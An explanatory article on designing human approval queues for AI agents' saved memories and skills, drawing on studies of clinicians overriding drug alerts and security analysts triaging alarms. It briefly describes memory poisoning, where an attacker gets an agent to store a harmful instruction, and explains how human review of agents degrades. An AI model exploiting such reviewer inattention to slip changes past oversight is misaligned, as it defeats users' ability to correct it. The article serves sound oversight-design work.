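# Human review of what AI agents learn and remember: designing approval queues that reviewers use

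## Agent memory, approval queues and why reviewers stop looking

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks such as reading mail, editing files, running searches, and filling in forms. Many agents now keep information between sessions, such as facts about the user, preferences, standing instructions, and written procedures for recurring jobs (which developers call skills). This information is the agent's state. Because it changes what the agent does later, some systems have a review gate, which requires a person to approve each new entry before it takes effect. The gate is useful only to the extent that this person pays attention.

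Suppose a shop owner clears her inbox every Monday with an agent's help, and after a few weeks tells it to keep the routine. *Skill Workshop*, the June 2026 announcement of a feature in the personal agent OpenClaw, uses much the same example, in which a user asks for a reusable inbox routine, the agent drafts one, and the user adds a rule about important senders before accepting it. Now suppose the shop owner's draft contains one mistake. On the Monday from which the agent learned, every message from her packaging supplier was a receipt for a bill she had already paid, so the draft includes a line that archives the supplier's mail. The line looks sensible, but three weeks later the supplier sends an unpaid invoice, and it goes into the archive unread.

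If the agent had only misfiled one message, she could have moved it back. OpenClaw observed that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how future work gets done. The way memory is saved and loaded makes this worse. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the manual page for its Hermes agent, describes two short text files, one of working notes and one about the user, which the program copies into the model's standing instructions at the start of each session. A new entry therefore has no effect until the next session, when the user is busy with something else. Hermes also saves entries unprompted, in a background review after a turn, so the user may never have thought about the entry.

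Bad entries can also multiply. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a wrong record as an example, does the current task badly because of it, and stores the result as another example. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with rules that an agent infers from its own work. A faulty rule shapes later tasks, and the agent writes it into memory again when it summarises them. Deleting the original then leaves the copies. Even when an entry has not been copied this way, the user may delete the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

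### The life of a proposed change

When a change goes through a gate, the agent first proposes new text or an edit to old text, and the program holds the proposal in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, has the program compare the proposed entry with the current state and show the reviewer the difference. The agent's memory searches do not return the entry until the reviewer commits it. The reviewer approves or rejects the entry, and the system records who decided, when, and any reason the reviewer gave. Some gates also let the reviewer ask for a revision. With one of these, the shop owner could have told the agent to archive only the supplier's receipts.

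Proposals can wait for days, and the agent's state may change in the meantime. Without a safeguard, a person could then approve one text and activate another. In the September 2026 version of the OpenClaw gate, documented in OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, each proposed edit was tied to a fingerprint of the skill it would change. If someone changed that skill first, the proposal went stale and could no longer take effect. Hermes applies the same rule to edits and deletions of memory entries.

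Activation copies the draft into live use. At this point, OpenClaw's gate ran a second security scan and saved recovery data before changing the live files. The last stage, removal, uses that data. Full rollback restores the earlier version and also removes whatever the agent built on the bad entry, so it needs provenance, the record of where each entry came from and what the agent derived it from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes much the same sequence. It found 200 works that touched on writing to an agent's state, 87 on validating what the agent had written, and 27 on rollback, which is why so much about review gates has to come from other fields.

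Approval gates of this kind are mostly optional. Hermes saves without asking unless the user turns approval on, which Nous Research recommends to people whose agent has saved a wrong assumption about them. OpenClaw has moved away from holding changes for review. ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, dates the end of the original proposal system to a beta release of 15 October 2026. According to the November manual for OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, learned skills take effect at once, with the previous version saved and an undo button. A user who wants the agent's background learning to wait for review must choose a separate mode. Undo requires no work from the user when a change is good, but it helps only if somebody notices a bad one, and a mistake such as archiving an invoice produces no error message.

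### Counting the errors

A reviewer's work depends heavily on how many of the items she reviews are bad, a number people tend to leave out. In an invented example, an agent used by a whole office proposes 2,000 changes to its state, and 20 of them are bad. A bad change might be an honest mistake, an outdated fact or the result of memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets the agent to save a harmful instruction. An automatic check flags the changes that look suspicious and passes the rest.

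| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless changes | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

Four measures come out of the table:

- The base rate is the share of all items that are bad: 20 of 2,000, or 1%.
- The miss rate is the share of bad items that the check lets through: 2 of 20, or 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 99 of 1,980, or 5%.
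- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are in fact bad: 18 of 117, or about 15%.

By most standards this is a good check. It finds nine bad changes in ten and leaves 95% of the harmless ones alone. Yet more than five of every six flags are false, simply because there are 99 times as many harmless changes as bad ones, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f*, the positive predictive value is

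*b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In this example, at least half of the flags would be true only if the check flagged no more than 18 of the 1,980 harmless changes, a false positive rate of 0.9%. If 20% of the changes were bad, about 82% of the flags would be true without any change to the check. So when a reviewer complains that the flags are nearly always wrong, the reason may be that bad changes are rare rather than that the check is poor.

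These measures apply to people too. If the reviewer sees all 2,000 changes and approves every one, she makes the right decision 99% of the time, but her miss rate is 100%.

### Overrides and approvals

Most of the evidence on tired reviewers comes from medicine, where the arrangement looks like the reverse of an approval queue. A doctor orders a drug, the software warns of an interaction or a high dose, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counts an override when the order stays as it was, or when the doctor orders the same prescription again within 48 hours. With an agent, the machine proposes and the person checks. But dismissing the alert and approving the request have the same effect, since both let the action proceed. A hospital's override rate and an agent's approval rate therefore count the same thing,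 and it is fair to set them side by side. (The vocabulary invites confusion here. To accept an alert is to heed it; to accept an agent's request is to wave it through.)

Neither rate proves carelessness. A reviewer with perfect judgement who saw only the 117 flagged changes would approve 99 of them, an override rate of 85%. If shown all 2,000 changes, the same reviewer would approve 99%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* likewise lists "patient has already tolerated" among the reasons that can justify overriding a medical alert.

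The approval rate also doesn't distinguish a good reviewer from a useless one. Suppose 20 of 2,000 changes are bad. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 and one who rejects 20 at random both approve 99%, but the second stops, on average, only one bad change in every five such batches. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how often a person follows a machine's recommendation from how well the person can tell cases apart. Only the second bears on rubber-stamping, which is approving items without examining them enough to notice a bad one. Measuring that ability requires knowing which items were bad.

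The analogy is imperfect because the doctor knows her reasons for the order that the software flags, while the shop owner is reading a draft that someone else wrote. An alert also signals a possible problem, but an approval request often appears only because every change in that category needs approval, so receiving one doesn't help the reviewer judge whether that particular change is suspect.

### Four reasons for poor review

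When review deteriorates, people usually blame alert fatigue, a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts that is attributed to the number of alerts or their poor quality. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of how researchers use a closely related term, found that many publications don't formally define it and that descriptions mix overload, desensitisation and scepticism. The term covers several causes that call for different remedies. The predictions about approval queues below are inferences, because they apply ideas from hospitals and psychology to memory review.

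Speed alone does not distinguish the causes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review time that falls while the approval rate stays constant, or that fails to rise as the agent's operations become more complex. These are reasonable warning signs, though review time would also fall at a constant approval rate if the reviewer had become better at the job.

The most obvious cause is too little time. A reviewer with sixty changes and half an hour has thirty seconds for each, which is not enough to trace a claim to its source. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call the clinical version cognitive overload. If it is the cause, clinicians should heed fewer alerts as their workload, the complexity of the work and the number of uninformative alerts increase. In an approval queue,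 the miss rate should rise with the number and length of the items and fall again on quiet days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds decision fatigue, in which repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful. In that case, they should miss more late in a sitting than early.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a stimulus after repeated exposure. The standard definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles, and habituation can happen even when the person has plenty of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue in these terms, with users getting used to confirmation prompts and beginning to approve without scrutiny. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* explains that the response declines towards a floor and recovers at least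 partly after a break. *Learning in Plants* adds that the decline spreads to similar stimuli and that a strong new stimulus brings the response back. A habituated reviewer should therefore miss more as she sees more prompts, even when the queue is short, and do better for a while after a holiday or a change in the prompt's appearance. A falling rejection rate would not be enough to show habituation, because the agent may have improved.

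A reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless changes from one source can reasonably spend less time on the next. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual test for complacency: people check less often than some normative rate, and failures follow. We therefore cannot call a quick approval complacent without an idea of how much checking the risk deserves. Justified trust should be selective, with the reviewer moving quickly when a source has a clean record, slowing down for a new source, and checking again once a bad item turns up. But even 300 harmless changes in a row cannot safely rule out a base rate of 1% bad changes, because at that rate such a run would still occur about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049).

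Reviewers can defer to a machine's suggestion even when the machine has no track record. They stop looking because the agent proposed the entry or a second model labelled it safe. Psychologists call this automation bias, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition that includes both missing a problem because the machine failed to detect it and following a machine's wrong directive. To detect this bias, one could show the same entry to two comparable groups of reviewers, one with the label and one without, and compare their decisions. One could also ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the machine's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches, and notes that reliance can't be inferred when the person's first judgement already matched the advice. An ordinary approval log records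 only the final click, so nobody can tell from it whether the reviewer deferred to the agent or agreed with it.

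## What clinicians do with frequent medication alerts

A hospital's prescribing software also records little more than the final click, but researchers can use the patient's chart to work out whether the click was right. They have done this since the early 2000s, mostly for the warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. They studied doctors, nurses and pharmacists, not people approving an agent's memories, so any lesson for a memory queue is an inference.

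### How often they override

In the studies that van der Sijs reviewed in 2006, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of drug safety alert. The main exception was warnings of a serious overdose, of which they overrode about one in four. That figure comes from a study in which clinicians overrode 90% of alerts overall, so they were still reading alerts closely enough to pick out a dangerous dose. Severity made little difference in another study, where clinicians overrode 89% of the most serious interaction warnings and 85% of the least serious.

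The 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covered 23 studies and found nearly the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%. The 46.2% figure is questionable because it comes from a study of a 793-bed teaching hospital where clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The review lists six kinds of alert for that hospital, so the two figures probably differ because they include different kinds.

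O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, gathered 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The interval describes uncertainty about the average. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and a hospital that newly installs such software could have a rate anywhere in that range or outside it. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

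Part of the spread comes from how responses are recorded. Many physicians in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* apparently heeded an alert and then prescribed the same thing again, so a log that ignored repeat orders would have made them look more compliant than they were. An agent's log can mislead in a similar way if a user rejects a memory and the agent saves it again with different wording.

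### Whether the overrides were wrong

To judge overrides, researchers usually write criteria for each kind of alert, draw a sample of overrides, and have pharmacists or physicians read the charts. In the studies that the 2020 review covered, these judges agreed well, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But judges who agree may still not know everything the doctor knew at the bedside, and some of the overrides they judged inappropriate may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down.

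PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, reports nearly 340,000 overrides over three years at the 793-bed hospital. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but the rate varied widely by type of alert. Judges approved of 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of those for allergies. They approved of only 2.2% of the overrides when the software suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidneys, and 26.4% when it did so because of the patient's age.

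Other studies show the same contrast between kinds of alert. A second summary, from PSNet (2019), covers more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings for hospital patients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides, in and out of hospital, to be appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports almost the same override rate, 78.2%, for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, but only 29.4% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care. Clinicians accepted 40% of them, and 68.2% of the sampled overrides were appropriate.

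Multiplying the two rates gives a rough count of wrong overrides per hundred alerts. The last row adds age-related alerts in intensive care, from the 2020 review.

| Kind of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, hospital patients | 81% | over 96% | about 3 | PSNet |
| Interaction, primary care | 60% | 68% | about 19 | *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* |
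| Kidney-related, outpatients | 78% | 29% | about 55 | *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* |
| Age-related, intensive care | 2% | 14% | about 2 | *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* |

These counts are approximate, partly because of how the researchers drew their samples. All 496 overrides in the interaction study came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most, and frequent overriders also supplied two thirds of the kidney sample. Even so, the first and third rows have nearly the same override rate but differ almost twentyfold in mistakes. The appropriateness rate can be misleading on its own. In the last row, nearly all the overrides were wrong, but clinicians overrode so few alerts that they made few mistakes overall.

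A change of software at one Boston hospital shows how far an override rate can move for reasons that have nothing to do with the reviewer's attention. In its intensive-care units between 2009 and 2011, under a system that staff had tuned over many years, clinicians overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts, and judges found 27% of those overrides appropriate. After the hospital moved to a commercial system, the override rate rose to 97.1%, and the appropriate share of the overrides that judges examined rose to 87.5%. About half of those overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the old software had never flagged. If the examined overrides were typical, wrong ones fell from about 54 to about 12 per hundred alerts while the override rate got worse. (The hospital also had about five times as many alerts in all, so the total number of mistakes need not have fallen.)

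The same could happen in a memory queue. If an agent starts proposing many trivial facts, such as the shop owner's opening hours in four wordings, her approval rate will rise and a larger share of her approvals will be right. Neither figure would show whether she still notices the line that archives the supplier's invoices.

The owner of an approval gate needs to know its miss rate, which clinical studies seldom report. Van der Sijs's review describes a study that comes close, in which clinicians overrode 48% of correct dose warnings for kidney patients. But overriding a correct warning can be the right decision, because a drug's benefit can outweigh a real risk and a doctor can monitor the patient for problems. In another study in that review, reviewers agreed with the physician in 95.6% of the cases where the physician had overridden a valid alert. An agent's proposed memories have fewer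 such complications, since the user gains nothing by approving a false fact about a supplier. Standing instructions are harder to judge, because a rule that is right on most days can occasionally cause harm.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to more than 90% in another. A single overall figure would mean little, because how often clinicians are wrong to override depends on the alert.

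### What happened to the patients

The best evidence on harm comes from six intensive-care units at the same Boston hospital, between July 2016 and April 2017. Two clinical pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides against preset criteria and found 81.6% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, then looked for injuries from the drug in question. The 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that they found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per hundred inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per hundred appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Those patients also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer.

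The judges' ratings therefore reflected a real difference, and the warnings that clinicians wrongly dismissed did carry information. The study cannot prove that the overrides caused the injuries. Of the 56 injuries, 52 were only possible cases, meaning that something else could have explained them, and the definition of injury included a worrying heart tracing as well as symptoms. Still, for every kind of alert, injuries were more common after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. The rates were 11.5 against 0.6 per hundred for allergy alerts and 11.4 against 2.0 for interaction alerts. Four other studies in the review also found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

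Because appropriate overrides were so much more common, the rates imply that about three quarters of the 56 injuries followed an override that the pharmacists had endorsed. Harm can therefore occur even when a reviewer makes a defensible decision each time, and someone who judged the unit's prescribing by its injuries alone would have blamed mainly appropriate decisions.

Most inappropriate overrides hurt nobody. Even in intensive care, reviewers found no injury from more than 80% of them. In the older studies that van der Sijs collected, adverse events followed between 2.3% and 6% of all overrides, and hardly any were preventable in the two studies that assessed this. Clinicians therefore get very little feedback from their mistakes. The owner of an agent probably gets less, since a wrong memory can sit unused for months, and a few months without problems are little evidence that she reviewed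 well.

### More alerts, and the same alert again

Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians override alerts because they are overloaded or because they have got used to them, which the researchers call desensitisation. If overload is the cause, clinicians with heavier burdens should respond differently from those with lighter ones. If it is desensitisation, the response to a new alert should decline after its first months. Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts, while desensitisation calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

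The team used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 326,000 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine or order a test. The main results concern the reminders, because clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the acceptance rate could hardly fall.

To test overload, the researchers compared clinicians with one another. The likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated one already shown to the same clinician for the same patient that year. These decreases are relative, so a 30% drop from the median acceptance rate of 19.4% would leave about 13.6%. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8%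 of them, and the others accepted 26.7%.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that volume wears reviewers out, though people often cite it for that claim. If a clinician has time to act on only one reminder per visit and always picks the most useful, her acceptance rate falls by 24% when the number of reminders goes from 3.2 to 4.2, although she does as much good as before. This limit would account for most of the 30% drop. The study could not rule this out, because nobody had checked which of more than a million alerts deserved a response.

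Clinicians may also have had good reason to override repeated alerts. Those who had overridden a reminder once overrode later copies of it 87.9% of the time, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. A doctor who has already decided that a patient tolerates a combination of drugs has no reason to decide again when the alert reappears at each renewal. But clinicians were less consistent after accepting a reminder, overriding later copies 51.9% of the time. Repetition thus reduces attention whether the first answer was yes or no, and reviewers are likely to pay less attention to a proposed memory that returns to their queue each week.

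Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. This is weak evidence that being busy doesn't matter, because visits per year mostly measure how many days someone works, and the records didn't cover time pressure or interruptions on a given day. The study did not examine situations like that of the shop owner with sixty items to review in half an hour.

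The test of desensitisation had far less data. Only six reminders were new during the study, ran for at least six months and reached enough clinicians, 46 in all. Response to one reminder peaked early and then declined, but it was for flu vaccination in people over 65, who may have had the vaccine elsewhere by late winter. Response to two others rose slowly before falling, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support desensitisation, but acknowledged that their clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, may have had little responsiveness left to lose. If habituation spreads to similar prompts, as it does in laboratory work, clinicians would already be habituated to a new reminder in the same style of box.

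An earlier study cited by Ancker and colleagues did find a decline. Its alerts invited doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Van der Sijs likewise described a hospital where override rates rose from about 50% to 75% in five years. Habituation could explain both changes, but so could doctors running out of suitable patients or a slow accumulation of poor alerts. A memory queue is in some ways closer to the earlier study than to the New York clinics, because its first users have never seen such a prompt before.

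Comparisons between hospitals have not settled whether clinicians override a larger share of alerts when they get more of them. Van der Sijs found no visible relation between the number of alerts per order and the share overridden, but there were few studies to compare, and differences in which alerts hospitals show may have hidden a relation. Two smaller studies cited by Ancker and colleagues give more direct evidence. In one, expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides of interaction warnings, and the only factor associated with them was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time. In the other, a randomised trial of public-health messages, each additional message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Recall is not the same as good judgement, but randomisation rules out the explanation that busier people get worse messages.

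These results are fairly good evidence against surrounding an important item with trivial ones when a reviewer has to decide on it. They don't show how quickly a reviewer's performance declines over months, or the maximum number of memory proposals a person can handle in a day.

Who reviews the items may matter as much as how many there are. Nurse practitioners in the New York clinics accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, while physicians who worked beside them and saw the same prompts accepted 0.2%. The difference was more than fourfold after adjustment. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely, or defer more to the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

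Clinicians can review alerts badly even when they don't override them automatically. In *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010) observed clinicians in a simulation and found that they mostly handled alerts correctly, but often on the basis of mistaken rules and reasoning. The same reasoning may lead to the wrong decision in the next case. The researchers were also uneasy about the stock reason "will monitor", which the 2020 review lists among the most common reasons for overriding. Selecting it takes one click and doesn't commit anyone to monitoring. If a memory gate offers a ready-made reason such as "looks fine", reviewers will probably select it often.

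### Measuring fatigue

The study of the 793-bed hospital counted and evaluated overrides. PSNet's summary describes it as an illustration of how alert fatigue compromises patient safety. That may be right, but "fatigue" implies a decline, and the study did not show that the same clinicians had once responded better.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Only one stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve of the 22 reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates, and three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Much of the literature on alert fatigue therefore measures the number of alerts, which is a suspected cause, or overrides, which may be sensible, rather than fatigue itself.

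Ray and colleagues propose a stricter measure. They would establish a baseline for how often people respond appropriately, then look for a statistically significant and sustained fall from it, after controlling for other influences on how people respond. Appropriate responses include justified overrides, so a doctor who dismisses a hundred useless warnings would not count as fatigued. A brief dip during a hard week would not count as fatigue either. The team present the measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It would also take continuing work, because someone has to judge responses for the baseline and keep judging them afterwards.

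They also suggest a quicker check, which is to compare override rates across kinds of alert. If people override every kind at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible cause. If the rates differ greatly, people are still distinguishing between alerts, perhaps badly, and the better remedy may be to explain the neglected alerts more clearly. By this test, clinicians in the Boston intensive-care units still seem to distinguish between alerts, since they overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts and 2.3% of age-related ones during the same months.

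The clue can mislead in approval queues, because a reviewer who has learned to approve one category without reading it, while attending to the others, will also show very different rates. The shop owner might question every proposed change to her payment instructions and approve every "routine" inbox rule unread. Her rates would look discriminating, but one of those unread rules would still send the supplier's invoice to the archive.

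The proposed measure applies more easily to approval queues, but the baseline has to track bad items separately. Otherwise, a reviewer who approves everything can still be right 99% of the time, as in the office example.

### What alerts achieve anyway

Alerts can improve care even when clinicians often override them. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. The trials tested on-screen tools that prompted clinicians toward recommended care, including reminders as well as warnings. In the control groups, a median of 39.4% of patients received the care the software would have recommended. The software raised this share by 5.8 percentage points on average, and by 4.4 points for prescribing.

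That average gain is modest, and most patients in a typical trial still did not receive the recommended care. Results also varied widely. A quarter of the trials reported improvements of 10 points or more, one as high as 62, and Kwan and colleagues could explain little of the variation. Only 17 of the 122 trials had considered alert fatigue in designing or delivering the system. Those did 1.7 points better than the rest, a difference well within the range of chance, so the trials don't show whether designing against fatigue helps.

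Changing what clinicians do is easier than changing what happens to patients. In the 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints such as blood-pressure targets or bleeding, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of literature from 1990 to the end of 2024, found only eight eligible controlled studies of these alerts, although hospitals and pharmacies use them almost everywhere. The review started from the premise that their effect on patients was unproven.

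Newer evidence on errors is more encouraging. In August 2026, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* reported on a meta-analysis of 74 randomised trials, which found that digital tools in primary care can significantly reduce medication errors. The interventions in 59 of the papers included decision support. The most successful set-ups combined several components and fitted into everyday practice, so the reduction can't be attributed to alerts alone.

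Family doctors seem to both value alerts and find them troublesome. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of what they think about alerts and prompts. Doctors valued them as a safeguard and as a nudge to make a decision on a busy day. They also complained that there were too many and that they were often inaccurate, and some thought the constant interruptions themselves put patients at risk. Removing an approval gate because its users complain about it may therefore take away something they would miss.

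A safeguard can also fail because people don't use it, and override rates don't capture this. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) examined how often clinicians opened or responded to these systems when they had the chance, whether or not they agreed with them. Across 55 studies, the pooled rate of use was 34.2%. About two thirds of clinicians used the system at least once, but they used it on only about a quarter of the occasions when they could have. Estimates varied very widely between studies, and 388 of the 443 otherwise eligible studies did not report use. Since researchers are more likely to publish a good figure than a bad one, the true rate may be lower.

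Kouri and colleagues found that clinicians used a system more when its developers had formally checked the patient data it relied on, and when the developers had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the price of a drug. They found no such association for the content of the advice or the software's features, though they describe their analysis as exploratory.

For a memory gate, the equivalent of non-use is a queue that nobody opens. The proposals stay in quarantine, the agent continues without them, and the user notices only that it never seems to learn. She may then turn the gate off, even if her approval log shows no mistakes.

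## What security analysts and computer users do with warnings

Analysts in a security operations centre are employed to review the alerts that monitoring software raises about a company's network and decide which ones point to an attack. They resemble the reviewer of an agent's memories more closely than a prescribing doctor does, because they judge items they did not write and must find very few bad ones among a great many harmless ones. But they are trained staff looking at network traffic, so any lesson for a memory queue is again an inference.

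### What analysts call a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 people at seven security operations centres, five of which were in the UK. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is one person's impression, and it describes a positive predictive value of 1% (one alarm in 100 is real), not a false positive rate of 99%. Survey respondents who gave numbers differed widely. One found one real threat in every 100 alerts he investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

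An earlier interview study had reported, surprisingly, that analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues found that the term covered two things. In a false alarm, the software reports a security event that did not happen. In a benign trigger, the software correctly detects what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule that detects outdated Java will fire constantly at a company that knowingly runs it because its older systems need it. Interviewees attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers.

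False alarms and correct but harmless alerts call for different remedies. Better detection can reduce false alarms, but the Java rule already works perfectly, and recognising its alert as harmless takes knowledge of the company. Analysts can't always switch such a rule off, either. One centre had a customer who sold drop tables, a kind of folding furniture, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The centre had to keep the rule because a real attack would look much the same.

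An approval gate that holds every change of a certain kind will produce mostly benign triggers. If the shop owner's agent must ask before it edits anything about payments, it will correctly ask when she changes banks, but she may still come to see these requests as false alarms.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied what triggered alerts at the security centre that protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, and the researchers sorted them by cause with help from two of the centre's analysts.

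| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Attack that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

Nearly 2.7 million of the benign triggers came from tests the centre had arranged with outside security firms. The true share of benign triggers is probably higher than 49%, because the researchers counted only clear cases. Even with the analysts' help, they could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts.

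The last row represents 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000. One break-in set off 1,101 of them and two more attacks set off the other 13, so the team had three successful attacks to find in these alerts over nineteen months. Software blocked 45% of the alerts automatically, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours every day only on alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each one. Rare attacks may be harder to detect even when there is enough time, a problem researchers have studied in airport screening.

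Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no network alert that could have revealed them. Account owners noticed two of these, and other people or tools detected the other two. Similarly, a reviewer can't catch a bad memory that the gate doesn't hold for review, however carefully she works.

### What makes an alarm usable

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from their interviews that an alarm should have five properties. It should be reliable, which many are not, because their rules look for internet addresses that attackers soon abandon. It should be explainable. Commercial tools often hide their logic behind a one-sentence description, and an incident responder said he could not have much respect for an alarm that gave no reason. It should be analytical, meaning that the tool helps analysts reason about questions such as whether the activity is still going on. It should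 be contextual, taking account of the machine and the business behind it. One team had been misled by a customer whose traffic stopped every Friday because that was a day off. Finally, it should be transferable, meaning that the tool can adapt to a particular organisation.

These are the views of a small group, and the researchers turned them into recommendations without testing whether such alarms lead to better decisions. The analysts had more confidence in alarms whose rules they had written for their own environment. The shop owner may likewise take a request more seriously if it follows from her own instruction to ask before changing anything about suppliers.

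Usable alarms matter partly because analysts can classify an alarm correctly without understanding its cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European centre six cases each from the centre's own records. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why. They classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), but only 22 of the 57 explanations they gave for correct answers identified the real cause (39%).

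In one case, a developer's ordinary work had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called it false, but only one of them knew why. Some just said that the activity looked normal, a judgement that fails when an attack looks normal too. Van der Sijs and colleagues saw much the same in clinicians handling drug alerts. The comparison is a little unfair to the analysts, who had about five minutes per case and had to write something a colleague could use. An expert can recognise a pattern without being able to explain it quickly.

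The study also reports a miss rate, which is rare in this field. Two of the six cases were real threats, and the analysts missed them in 5 of 24 attempts, or 21%. The miss rate in real work could be higher, because a third of the cases in the exercise were threats, while almost none of the alerts on a normal day are.

Confidence and experience were poor guides to the quality of an explanation. One of the three weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and felt sure of the answers, but had not looked at the detailed fields in the alerts. Others complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the centre's database. Moosmann and colleagues suggest that the analysts could not find and organise it in the time they had. A memory gate that links to the source conversation could have the same problem, because the reviewer still has to open the link and find the relevant sentence.

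### The popular figures

Academic reviews of alert fatigue in these centres deal largely with remedies. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues published one, *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres*, in ACM Computing Surveys in 2025. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where they work, says on its page *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* that the review covers the causes of alert fatigue and the limits of current solutions. The solutions fall into three groups: automating the work, giving analysts better tools, and having people and AI systems share the decisions.

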